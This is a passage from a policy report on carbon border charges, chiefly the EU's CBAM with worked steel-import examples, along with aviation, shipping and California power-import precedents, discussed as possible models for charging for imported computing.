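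South Korea and Tokyo go further and make large users responsible for emissions from the electricity they buy. Korea's ETS, which began in 2015, covers companies that emit more than 125,000 tonnes a year and single sites that emit more than 25,000, including emissions from purchased power. If its electricity emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, a data centre drawing a steady 7 MW reaches the site threshold. The government gives away most allowances, so the charge falls mainly on companies that emit more than their allocation. Tokyo's scheme, which began in 2010, applies to buildings and factories that use energy equal to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year, which a data centre reaches at well under 1 MW. Owners must cut emissions below a past level or buy credits from others who have cut more. Several of China's regional carbon markets, including Beijing's, also count purchased electricity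 and cover data centres.

Charging both the power station and its customer would be double counting in a European market. It makes more sense in Korea and China, where the state has long controlled electricity prices and generators cannot freely pass on their carbon costs. Without a direct obligation, a data centre there would face almost no carbon price, however much the power station paid.

Some technology companies charge themselves for their emissions. Microsoft has run an internal carbon fee since 2012. Its divisions pay into a central fund according to their emissions, and the fund pays for clean energy and efficiency. The fee had reached 15 dollars a tonne by 2019, and Microsoft later extended it to emissions from suppliers. By Microsoft's own count, its total emissions in the 2024 financial year were still about 23% higher than in 2020, largely because it was building so many data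 centres. Emissions might have risen faster without the fee, but outsiders cannot check this. An internal fee can help managers compare projects, but the company keeps the money and can lower the price whenever it limits growth.

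## How the EU charges for carbon in imported goods

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has put a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods since 1 January 2026. In *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026*, a survey for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Triplicane, Cosbey and colleagues (2026) call it the first working border carbon adjustment based on an emissions trading system. Anyone designing a charge on imported computing would probably start from the CBAM's rules.

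### Goods and electricity only

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) establishes the CBAM and applies it only to the goods in its first annex. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which began the latest round of changes, lists these as aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. The charge arises when customs officers release a good for free circulation in the EU. A firm in Lyon that rents servers in Virginia has nothing to declare at customs, so it owes no CBAM charge. Neither the amendments of October 2025 nor the deal that negotiators reached on 1 December 2026 adds a service to the list.

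The Commission also considered extending the charge from electricity to products made with it, but decided against this. Its reason, given in a footnote to the 2025 proposal, is that virtually every product takes electricity to make, so working out the electricity share of every possible import would be unfeasible. That is a good reason not to cover all goods at once, but a much weaker one for leaving out a single product that uses a great deal of electricity, as a supporter of charging for computing would presumably reply.

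Goods from a few countries are exempt because their producers already pay the EU's carbon price or one linked to it. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the EU ETS, and Switzerland has linked its own carbon market to it.

### Registering to import

Suppose an Italian distributor buys 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil (sheet steel in rolls) from a Turkish mill and brings it through customs in August 2026. Before importing, the distributor must become an "authorised CBAM declarant". It applies to its national authority through an online registry, where it must prove that it has no outstanding tax debts, declare that it has not seriously broken customs or tax law in the past five years, and show that it can pay. An importer based outside the EU must work through a customs agent who takes on the same duties. The Turkish mill owes the EU nothing. The EU charges a company that its own authorities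 can reach, and the buyer and seller decide who bears the cost through the price they agree for the steel.

Importers are exempt if their covered goods total no more than 50 tonnes a year, though this exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. Triplicane and colleagues report that this rule, which replaced a narrower exemption in 2025, should exempt about 182,000 more importers while keeping 99% of the emissions in the scheme. The Commission has to check the threshold every year and adjust it if more than 1% of emissions fall outside the scheme.

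An importer that exceeds the exemption threshold owes the charge on everything it brought in that year. At the rate worked out below for coil from a typical blast furnace, importing a 51st tonne would trigger a charge of about 2,800 euros. A firm near the limit therefore has a reason to put off its last order until January.

### Measuring the emissions, or using a default

The law defines embedded emissions as the direct emissions from making a good plus the emissions from generating the electricity used to make it. For steel, the importer currently pays only for the direct emissions. Triplicane and colleagues note that electricity counts only for cement and fertilisers. If a mill melts scrap with coal-fired power, the importer therefore pays nothing for the emissions from that power. A scheme for computing would need to count electricity, because it causes nearly all of a data centre's emissions.

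The mill measures emissions at its plant and divides them among its production processes, under rules that National Law Review summarises. It then adds the emissions from making any covered materials it bought, such as pig iron or slab. An independent, accredited verifier checks the figures, and the importer uses them in its declaration.

If the mill does not provide verified data, the importer uses the Commission's default value for that product and country. GreenSutra's *What CBAM default values apply to steel exports from Türkiye?*, a consultancy's guide, gives 2.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of hot-rolled Turkish steel. A mark-up of 10% applies in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up makes it more expensive to import steel without verified data, which gives mills with lower emissions a reason to have them verified.

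The defaults also partly reflect how much protection each industry won through lobbying, so they are a poor guide to what a foreign plant emits. According to Miquel, a specialist interviewed by S&P Global, the European steel industry wanted the highest values it could get, above all for China, and largely succeeded. Fertilisers, which European farmers buy, carry a mark-up of only 1%. In July 2026 the Commission corrected missing and wrong entries in the defaults that had made it impossible to calculate some charges properly, according to Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026).

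### The formula

An importer surrenders one CBAM certificate for each tonne of emissions it has to pay for:

**Certificates = embedded emissions − free allocation adjustment − deduction for carbon prices paid abroad**

The adjustment exists because EU steelmakers still get most of their allowances free. If importers paid for every tonne while their European rivals paid for only a few, the CBAM would be a tariff with a green label. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets out how to calculate it:

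**Adjustment = tonnes of product × benchmark × CBAM factor × correction factor**

The benchmark represents the emissions of an efficient European plant making the same product. For hot-rolled coil, EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* gives benchmarks of 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel from a blast furnace, 0.481 for steel from direct reduced iron (iron ore stripped of oxygen without melting, usually with natural gas) and 0.072 for steel from melted scrap. The CBAM factor is the share of free allocation that remains. It is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034. The correction factor reduces all free allocation if industry's claims exceed the supply. The calculations below set it to 1, which means no reduction.

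Small changes in a benchmark can greatly change what an importer owes. A draft from November 2025 set the benchmark for direct reduced iron at 1.033. Steel from a mill emitting 1 tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel would then have faced no charge in 2026, while steel from a scrap-based mill with much lower emissions would have been charged. To fix this, the Commission created a separate, lower benchmark of 0.481. At a certificate price of 82.32 euros, an importer now owes about 44 euros per tonne of steel from the first mill.

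Electricity gets no adjustment, because power stations in the EU get no free allowances for generating it. Importers of electricity have therefore owed the full charge since it began. If the EU treated computing like electricity, importers of computing would also owe the full charge from the start.

### A thousand tonnes of steel in 2026 and 2034

The table shows three cases for the Italian distributor's 1,000 tonnes. In the first, the mill uses a blast furnace and has verified emissions of 2 tonnes per tonne of steel. In the second, the importer has no verified data and uses the Turkish default with the blast-furnace benchmark. In the third, the coil is made from melted scrap, with verified direct emissions of 0.3 tonnes per tonne of steel. The 2 and the 0.3 are illustrative round numbers. The table uses the certificate price for the third quarter of 2026, 82.32 euros, for both years.

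| | Blast furnace, verified | Blast furnace, default value | Scrap, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions, 2026 (tonnes) | 2,000 | 2,673 | 300 |
| Free allocation adjustment, 2026 | −1,336 | −1,336 | −70 |
| Certificates, 2026 | 664 | 1,337 | 230 |
| **Cost, 2026 (euros)** | **54,700** | **110,100** | **18,900** |
| Embedded emissions, 2034 (tonnes) | 2,000 | 3,159 | 300 |
| Free allocation adjustment, 2034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
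| Certificates, 2034 | 2,000 | 3,159 | 300 |
| **Cost, 2034 (euros)** | **164,600** | **260,000** | **24,700** |

The charge on verified blast-furnace coil triples, from 55 to 165 euros per tonne of steel. The charge on scrap-based coil rises by less than a third, because its adjustment was small.

The CBAM already rewards foreign steel mills at the full carbon price for improving an old plant, but not yet for replacing it with one that uses scrap. The adjustment depends on the benchmark rather than the mill's own emissions, so a blast furnace that cuts one tonne of verified emissions saves its customer a whole certificate, worth 82 euros, even in 2026. Switching from a blast furnace to scrap cuts 1.7 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, but it also brings a much lower benchmark, so it saves only 36 euros per tonne of steel in 2026, compared with 140 euros in 2034.

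The 2034 figures follow the law in force, and the Commission wants to change it. In July 2026 it proposed bringing back 15% of the free allocation that the CBAM was due to remove, which would put off the end of free allocation until 2038. It says this would slow the CBAM's phase-in and limit the remaining risk of carbon leakage, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* sets the two schedules side by side. For verified blast-furnace coil, with the benchmark and certificate price unchanged, they work out like this:

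| Year | CBAM factor in law | Charge per tonne of steel (euros) | Proposed factor | Charge per tonne of steel (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 55 | 97.5% | 55 |
| 2028 | 90% | 63 | 91.5% | 61 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 107 | 59% | 98 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 135 | 37.5% | 122 |
| 2034 | 0% | 165 | 15% | 148 |
| 2038 | 0% | 165 | 0% | 165 |

From 2031, European plants would get the extra free allowances only if they invested in cutting emissions. Delépine of Agence Europe reports that the Commission hopes Parliament and the member states will decide in the first quarter of 2027.

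Either way, the real bills will differ from these, because goods imported from 2027 are subject to new benchmarks, using the values in the European Commission's *Regulation 2026/1412* (2026), and the 2034 allowance price is unknown. If it were 140 euros, the bill for the same 1,000 tonnes would be 280,000 euros.

### Buying and surrendering certificates

CBAM certificates differ from EU ETS allowances because importers cannot trade them with each other and the authorities sell them without a cap. The CBAM therefore copies the EU ETS price without limiting the quantity of emissions.

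For goods imported in 2026, the certificate price is the average price at EU allowance auctions in the quarter of import, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026). EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* gives 75.36 euros for the first quarter and 75.28 for the second, and Crane's *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026) gives 82.32 for the third. The Commission published the first-quarter price on 7 April, after the quarter had ended, so a distributor reselling steel in January had to guess its carbon cost. From 2027 the price will change weekly.

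No importer has bought a certificate yet. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, sets out the dates:

- On 1 February 2027, sales open for emissions in goods imported during 2026.
- By 30 September 2027, the importer files its declaration for 2026 and surrenders the certificates.
- By 31 October 2027, it can ask the authorities to buy back any it did not need.
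- On 1 November 2027, the Commission cancels whatever is left from the 2026 batch.

At the end of each quarter from 2027, importers must also hold certificates for at least half of the emissions in their imports so far that year, after the free allocation adjustment. This stops a firm from importing all year and going bankrupt before the bill is due.

An importer pays a penalty of 100 euros, which rises with inflation, for each certificate it fails to surrender, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*. The importer must still surrender the missing certificates. Ignoring the deadline would add 66,400 euros to the Italian distributor's bill of 54,700 euros.

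### Credit for carbon prices paid abroad

If the Turkish mill has already paid for its emissions at home, the importer can deduct that payment from the charge. The original law included this principle, but the detailed rules came only in November 2026, more than ten months after importers began to owe the charge. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes these rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498.

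Importers can deduct carbon taxes, levies and fees from the EU charge, along with payments under compulsory trading schemes, including those in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The scheme must apply to goods for the home market as well as exports. Without that condition, a government could charge only its exporters to Europe and keep money that the EU would otherwise have collected.

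The deduction covers only what the producer actually paid. Suppose the mill emitted 2,000 tonnes making the coil, received 1,500 Turkish allowances free and bought the other 500 at 40 euros each. It paid 20,000 euros, an average of 10 euros per tonne emitted rather than the 40-euro allowance price. The distributor converts that sum into certificates at their average price for the year. At 82.32 euros each, that is 243 certificates, which reduces the distributor's bill from 54,700 euros to 34,700.

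Free allowances are a major reason the rules took so long. The price on an exchange is easy to look up, but the amount a plant paid depends on its free allocation, exemptions and refunds, which every country records differently. In August 2025, the Commission began asking for evidence on proof of payment, exchange rates and who could certify the figures, according to EU Reporter's *Carbon price paid in Third Countries* (2026). It had planned to consult on a draft in early 2026 but published one in May.

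Carbon credits were another difficulty because some countries let companies meet part of their obligation by paying for emission cuts elsewhere, which usually costs less than buying an allowance. The May draft accepted credits from the Paris Agreement's market, with a 10% limit, according to Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*.

The EU gives deductions only for explicit carbon prices. If a country makes its steelworks install expensive cleaner equipment, their customers in Europe get no deduction for that expense. This disadvantages governments that prefer regulation, but otherwise the EU would have to estimate the cost of environmental rules around the world, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of its own.

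The paperwork may cost more than it saves on 1,000 tonnes of coil. The mill has to fill in the Commission's template, keep payment records and pay an independent certifier. An importer can instead use the default carbon price the Commission publishes for the country, and must do so if it also used default emissions.

### The deal of 1 December 2026

Charging for steel but not for things made of steel creates a new kind of leakage. A European radiator maker pays more for its metal, whether local or imported, while a foreign rival can ship finished radiators into the EU without paying extra. In December 2025, the Commission proposed closing this gap by extending the charge to about 180 more products. The deal between the member states and Parliament raises that number to 417, starting on 1 January 2028.

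EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three tests for choosing them:

- Carbon must account for at least 5% of the product's total cost.
- Imports must make up at least 10% of the EU market.
- Making the product must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The additions are mostly industrial parts, and steel and aluminium make up almost 80% of their content on average. They would raise the annual value of imports under the CBAM from 111 billion euros to 265 billion.

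The deal also changes how importers count the emissions in electricity. The current default values assume that all imported power comes from fossil fuels, even when the exporting country generates most of its power from hydro or wind. The conditions for declaring actual emissions have proved very hard to meet, so a neighbouring country gains little by cleaning up its grid. The new method should make it easier for importers of clean power to pay less. The Commission would get stronger powers against resource shuffling by foreign producers.

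Governments insisted on an emergency brake, which Parliament had rejected in September. According to an industry specialist quoted in Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026), the EU could suspend the charge on a product if its price stayed 62% above the five-year average import price for six months. The suspension could apply for no more than one year in ten. The price threshold is high, since the full 2034 charge of 165 euros a tonne would add only 27% to the price of coil that normally costs 600 euros. The deal also allows exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). That vaguer clause seems more likely to matter.

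Makers of cars and farm machinery asked for a slower start. They argue that a product with hundreds of parts from several countries will rarely come with verified data for every part, so importers will use default emissions values and overpay. Experience with plain steel suggests they are right about the defaults. Parliament and the Council still have to formally adopt the deal before it becomes law.

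### Why chips and servers stay outside

The text of the deal had not appeared by 2 December, so the list of 417 products can't be checked yet. The 5% test still gives a good idea of which data-centre equipment could be on it. At 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and 80 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the carbon cost is 160 euros per tonne of steel. That reaches 5% only if the finished product costs 3,200 euros per tonne or less. Simple steel cabinets and cable trays might pass. Transformers and cooling machines usually cost several times that per tonne, so it is doubtful that they would.

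A rack of AI servers would not come close to meeting this test. Suppose it weighs 1.5 tonnes and costs 3 million euros. Even if it were solid aluminium smelted with coal power, at 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, the carbon cost would be 2,400 euros, or less than 0.1% of the price. The Commission's original proposal compared carbon cost with value added, which is less than the full price, but the rack would fail even if value added were only a tenth of the price. Chips cost far more by weight than racks do. Servers and chips are also not among the steel- and aluminium-heavy goods that the deal is meant to cover.

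The CBAM already applies to some of the imported materials used to build data centres, because its existing annex includes cement and steel structures. If a 100 MW site used 10,000 tonnes of imported steel, the charge in 2026 would be about 550,000 euros, on a project that costs 4 to 5 billion dollars. The CBAM therefore has almost no effect on the cost of building a data centre in Europe, and none on the cost of computing that a European company buys from a data centre abroad.

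### Early evidence on prices and trade

No importer has paid yet, so the evidence comes from market prices, estimates and models. European prices rose in January 2026 by 13 euros a tonne for flat steel such as coil and 9 euros for long products such as bars, according to the steel analysts MEPS International, cited in *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Sandbag. European steelmakers' own costs rose by less. Losing 2.5% of its free allowances costs an efficient blast furnace about 2.60 euros per tonne of steel at the first-quarter allowance price. Neder argues that prices rose more than costs because imports, which help set the market price, now carry a higher carbon cost than European steel.

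One month of prices is thin evidence, since steel prices often move by more than 13 euros for other reasons. Sandbag may also be biased, because it argues that the CBAM protects steelmakers well enough for them to manage with fewer subsidies. But prices moved in the direction theory predicts, which means that European manufacturers who buy steel are already paying for the scheme. Neder values the free allowances that steelworks lose in 2026 at about 230 million euros, or 2.5% of their allocation. The larger test of the CBAM is still to come, since losing the whole allocation would cost steelworks roughly 9 billion euros a year at today's prices.

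Charges on exporters vary widely by country. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM committee votes to accept benchmark and default emission values* (2025) estimated the charge on coil, using default emission values, at more than 500 euros a tonne for Indonesia, about 230 for India, and just over 80 for Vietnam and Turkey. In the same week, an Italian buyer agreed to buy a shipload of Indian coil for about 430 euros a tonne, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. At default values, the carbon charge would have added more than half to that price. If the mill could prove emissions of 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, the charge would fall below 90 euros. Much of the loss that exporters fear in the first years comes from missing data. They can reduce it by supplying that data, though this will be easier for a large mill than for a small foundry.

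Estimates of losses across whole economies come only from models. The United Nations' trade body, UNCTAD, simulated a border charge in *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021). In the simulation, adding the charge to an EU carbon price of 44 dollars a tonne cut carbon leakage from 13.3% to 5.2% of the emissions saved in Europe. Developing countries' incomes fell by 5.9 billion dollars a year, while those of developed countries rose by 2.5 billion. These amounts are out of date because the simulation came before the final law, with its narrow list of goods and slow phase-in, and the carbon price has since nearly doubled. The broader findings, that the charge reduces leakage and that poorer exporters bear a good part of the cost, are more believable.

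### Have other countries priced carbon in response?

The deduction gives foreign governments a strong reason to price carbon, because any carbon price they collect is money that would otherwise go to Europe. At first, the free allocation adjustment means a low foreign price is enough to cancel the EU charge. In the example, the 2026 charge is 54,700 euros on 2,000 tonnes of emissions, so a foreign carbon price of about 27 euros a tonne, paid on every tonne, would cancel it. By 2034, the foreign price would have to match the full EU price.

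Triplicane and colleagues list Turkey, India, Brazil and South Korea among the countries introducing or strengthening domestic carbon pricing. China's national carbon market expanded in 2025 to cover steel, cement and aluminium, which are all CBAM sectors. The European Commission counts some 80 carbon taxes and trading systems worldwide, which covered about 28% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025.

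It is hard to know how much of this the CBAM caused. The case for its influence is strongest in Turkey, which is the EU's second-largest supplier of CBAM goods by weight, according to Oral (2026), *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, and whose industry closely follows each quarterly certificate price. The case is weaker for China, which planned to bring heavy industry into its carbon market years before the EU passed the law and sells most of its steel at home. The CBAM probably brought some of these schemes forward. It has done less to raise their carbon prices, since a government can announce a carbon market but give away nearly all the allowances, leaving its producers paying almost nothing. For this reason, the EU counts only what a producer actually paid, a rule importers will first apply in 2027.

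### Border charges in other countries

The United Kingdom starts its own CBAM in January 2027, for aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. It leaves out imported electricity, and will not count emissions from electricity used in production until 2029 at the earliest. Importers need to register once their covered imports exceed £50,000 over twelve months. The government will charge a tax instead of selling certificates, and will set the rate for each sector every quarter after adjusting for the free allowances that British producers get. Illustrative rates that the tax authority published in October 2026 suggest a much lower cost than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026).

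Triplicane and colleagues describe several others. Serbia began taxing carbon-intensive imports in 2026, and Norway is considering a charge from 2027. In Australia, a government review recommended starting with cement and clinker, the material ground to make cement, and charging only for emissions above the baseline that Australian plants must meet. It also suggested spending the revenue on cleaner industry in the developing countries that pay the charge, whereas the EU's revenue goes into general budgets. Members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed carbon fees on imports, but none has passed. India chose to negotiate, and its trade agreement with the EU includes a CBAM annex promising dialogue and help for Indian exporters but no exemption.

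## Charging foreign airlines, shipping companies and power suppliers

The CBAM depends on customs checks. Computing bought from abroad never goes through customs, so carbon prices on flights, sea voyages and electricity are closer precedents. The EU tried to charge foreign airlines for emissions from long-haul flights and gave up. It now charges foreign shipping companies, and California has put a carbon price on power from other states since 2013.

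### Airlines

In December 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), upheld a law that made foreign airlines pay for emissions thousands of kilometres from Europe. From 1 January 2012, the law brought every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport into the ETS. Airlines of any nationality had to surrender allowances for the whole journey. They calculated their emissions by multiplying the fuel they burned by a standard factor.

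Each airline was accountable to one member state, which was the United Kingdom for American, Continental and United. An airline that surrendered too few allowances owed 100 euros for each tonne of emissions left uncovered and still had to surrender the missing allowances the following year. The member state would publish the airline's name and, if all other enforcement measures failed, could ask the European Commission to ban the airline from flying in the EU.

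Suppose a flight from San Francisco to Frankfurt burns 80 tonnes of fuel. It emits about 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly all of it outside EU airspace. At the 2012 allowance price of about 7 euros a tonne, covering the whole flight would have cost about 1,750 euros, or 6 euros for each of 300 passengers, and airlines got most of their allowances free. The cost was small at first, but foreign governments objected to Europe charging for flights over their territory. At 80 euros a tonne, covering the same flight would now cost 20,000 euros.

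The American airlines' trade association and three of its members sued in London in 2009, and the High Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They argued that the EU's emissions trading scheme regulated activity outside EU territory and amounted to a fuel tax, which the Open Skies agreement between the EU and the United States forbids.

The court reasoned that a plane on the ground in Frankfurt is physically within EU territory, so EU law applies to its operator. Airlines owe nothing for planes that only fly over Europe, and become liable only if they choose to run a route to or from an EU airport. The judges held that the EU may attach environmental conditions to that choice, even if the pollution begins partly elsewhere. They cited earlier rulings on competition law and on an oil spill beyond a country's territorial waters, in which EU law still applied within the EU despite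 events abroad.

The court distinguished the ETS from a fuel tax by looking at how much an airline would pay. A fuel tax rises with every tonne burned, at a rate the government sets in advance. Under the ETS, the cost also depended on an airline's free allowances and the market price, and an efficient airline could profit by selling spare allowances. The argument about free allowances is weaker now. Governments auctioned only 15% of aviation allowances at the time, but airlines have had to buy nearly all of theirs since 2026, so burning fuel now almost always costs them money. The argument about the market price is stronger, because the price still varies.

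The ruling had two limits. The judges checked for breaches of customary international law only by looking for "manifest errors" by the EU, which is a lenient test. And no government outside Europe had to accept the result. The airlines' global trade association, IATA (2011), warned on the day of the ruling that the scheme's success would depend on how other countries viewed it.

Foreign governments objected strongly to the EU rule requiring airlines to surrender carbon allowances for flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part without government permission, and ten Chinese and Indian airlines missed the deadline for reporting emissions. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU could in theory have banned the airlines that refused, but China could have done the same to European ones. In November 2012,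 before any airline had surrendered allowances for a long-haul flight, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe. The EU has kept most of those flights exempt since.

The pause was officially meant to give the UN's aviation body, ICAO, time to agree on a worldwide scheme, which it did in 2016. The scheme, CORSIA, makes airlines buy offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, but only for the industry's emissions above 85% of their 2019 level, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. Euronews (2026) cites an estimate that CORSIA covers about 60% of carbon dioxide emissions from international flights.

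EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was strong enough and, if not, to propose charging for more flights. The Commission found it too weak, and on 17 July proposed covering flights from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) to places within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's centre, according to its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The proposal would also cover business jet flights in both directions at any distance. Airlines could deduct what they spend on CORSIA. The Commission would review the scheme in 2032 and could then shrink it or consider extending it to all departing flights.

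From Frankfurt, that radius takes in Istanbul, Cairo and just about Dubai, but not New York, Delhi or Beijing. According to de Briant's *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules* (2026), the Commission limited the reach to avoid another backlash from the United States and China. The change would start in 2029. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) lists further exemptions, including flights to airports where the route's emissions are under 15,000 tonnes a year and flights to listed poor countries and small island states. In their *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), campaign groups and some companies had asked for the market to cover all departing flights.

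Until Parliament and the member states agree, the ETS covers flights within the European Economic Area and departures to the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The EU won in court fifteen years ago, but it still does not charge for a flight from San Francisco, and the Commission is not proposing to do so.

### Shipping

The EU ETS expanded to large ships in January 2024, on less demanding terms than the EU had sought before. The rules cover cargo and passenger ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) that call at EU ports, whatever their flag. According to the *FAQ* from EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, the registered owner is liable unless the company that manages the ship agrees to take over the duty. The owner often doesn't choose the route or speed, so member states must make sure it can recover the cost from whoever does.

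Emissions in EU ports and on voyages between them count in full, but only half count on voyages between an EU port and a foreign one. The European Commission says this lets the other country decide what to do about the rest. If a container ship emits 3,000 tonnes between Shanghai and Rotterdam, its owner needs 1,500 allowances, which cost 120,000 euros at 80 euros each. China could charge for the other 1,500 tonnes without making the owner pay twice for the same emissions.

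This way of counting would let the ship's operator cut the bill by stopping in Morocco, swapping a few containers and reporting a voyage from Tangier to Rotterdam. If that last leg emits 400 tonnes, the bill drops to 16,000 euros. To prevent this, the EU ignores container ships' stops at listed ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. These ports are within 300 nautical miles of an EU port, and transfers between ships make up more than 65% of their container traffic.

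In March 2025 the Commission reported no significant evidence of evasion, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector shows no significant evidence*. It was early to judge, because companies had to cover only 40% of their 2024 emissions, rising to 70% for 2025 and 100% from 2026. Avoiding the charge was therefore worth less than half of what it is worth now. Attacks in the Red Sea had also sent ships around Africa, which raised reported emissions by 14% in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025), and made traffic patterns harder to interpret. The Commission's July 2026 proposal would tighten the safeguards and cover some smaller ships.

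The penalty is the same 100 euros a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and the company must still surrender the allowances. If it fails to surrender them two years running, a member state can issue an expulsion order. Every EU country must then refuse entry to all the company's ships, and losing access to ports such as Rotterdam, Antwerp and Hamburg would ruin many shipping businesses.

Even so, over 11% of ship operators failed to comply in the first year, more than three times the rate among other companies in the ETS, according to Carbon Pulse's *Lost at sea* (2025). Some were probably confused, because thousands of companies had never held an allowance before. The first deadline was in September 2025 and the second a year later, so no country could have expelled anyone before autumn 2026, and the first year's results don't show how authorities will treat repeat offenders.

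The *ETS Maritime Revenue Study* (2026) from ECSA, which represents Europe's shipowners, projects that the industry will need about 90 million allowances a year from 2026, which would cost 7.2 billion euros at 80 euros each. Despite this cost, no government has forced the EU to back down on shipping, as China and the United States did over flights. Charging for only half a voyage must have helped. The practice of registering ships in Panama or Liberia may also have helped, because their governments have much less leverage over Europe.

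### The stalled global shipping charge

The UN's shipping body, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), was supposed to make regional charges less necessary. In April 2025 it approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set two targets for the emissions intensity of ships' fuel, one stricter than the other. Ships that missed a target would buy "remedial units", at 100 dollars a tonne for emissions between the two targets and 380 dollars a tonne for emissions beyond the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Ships that met both targets would pay nothing for their remaining emissions, so the charge would be weaker than the EU's in that respect, but it would apply worldwide.

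Delegates never adopted the net zero shipping framework. Mishra's *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (2025) reported that they voted in October 2025 to postpone the decision for a year. The talks resumed in London and ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Most countries backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any compulsory carbon price. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

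Delegates agreed on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways. It would start with a single target that splits into two at an unspecified date. It would also let shipping companies that miss their target invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and they might earn a return on those investments. Talks continue in April 2027, and the first year of compliance would be 2030 at the earliest.

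The delay leaves the EU's charge as the main carbon price on international shipping. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that shipowners want a global rule to replace it. The Commission has proposed a review to prevent double payment if the IMO ever agrees on such a rule.

### California's charge on imported power

California imports a large share of its electricity, some of it from coal plants in other states. If its ETS had covered only power stations inside the state, utilities could have bought more from outside and avoided the carbon price. State regulators cannot make an Arizona power station surrender allowances, so since 2013 they have charged the "first deliverer", which for imports is the company that holds the power as it enters California's grid. They can identify this company from the electronic tags that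 grid operators use to schedule power between regions. A company that has not surrendered enough allowances by the deadline must surrender four for each one it was short.

Counting the emissions is harder because electricity from every plant mixes in the grid, so nobody can tell which plant supplied a given megawatt-hour. In California, an importer that owns a plant or has contracted for its output reports that plant's emissions rate. If the source is unknown, the importer uses a default of 0.428 tonnes per MWh, about the rate of a gas plant.

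That gives importers a cheap way to cut their bills. For example, a supplier in Arizona might have a coal plant that emits 1 tonne per MWh and a dam that emits nothing. Each generates a million MWh a year. The supplier sells the coal power to a buyer in California and the hydropower to Phoenix. The table shows how the supplier can respond to an illustrative carbon price of 30 dollars a tonne.

| Supplier's choice | Emissions California counts (tonnes) | Allowance cost (million dollars) | Actual emissions (tonnes) |
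|---|---|---|---|
| Sell coal power to California | 1,000,000 | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| Swap the contracts, so California gets the hydropower | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sell the coal power through a trader, with no named source | 428,000 | 12.8 | 1,000,000 |
| Close the coal plant and build a wind farm for California | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the contracts takes some paperwork and saves 30 million dollars a year. The wind farm saves the same amount in allowances but costs several hundred million dollars to build. In the second row, which is pure resource shuffling, both plants run as before and Phoenix now gets coal power on paper.

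Total emissions can even rise. Unless California cancels the million allowances that the supplier no longer needs, refineries and other emitters in the state can use them.

Shuffling stops working once buyers in the regulated market have claimed all the clean power within reach. California is far from that point. Dams in the Pacific Northwest alone generate more electricity in a normal year than the state imports, so existing clean power could cover all of those imports on paper.

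### Trying to limit shuffling

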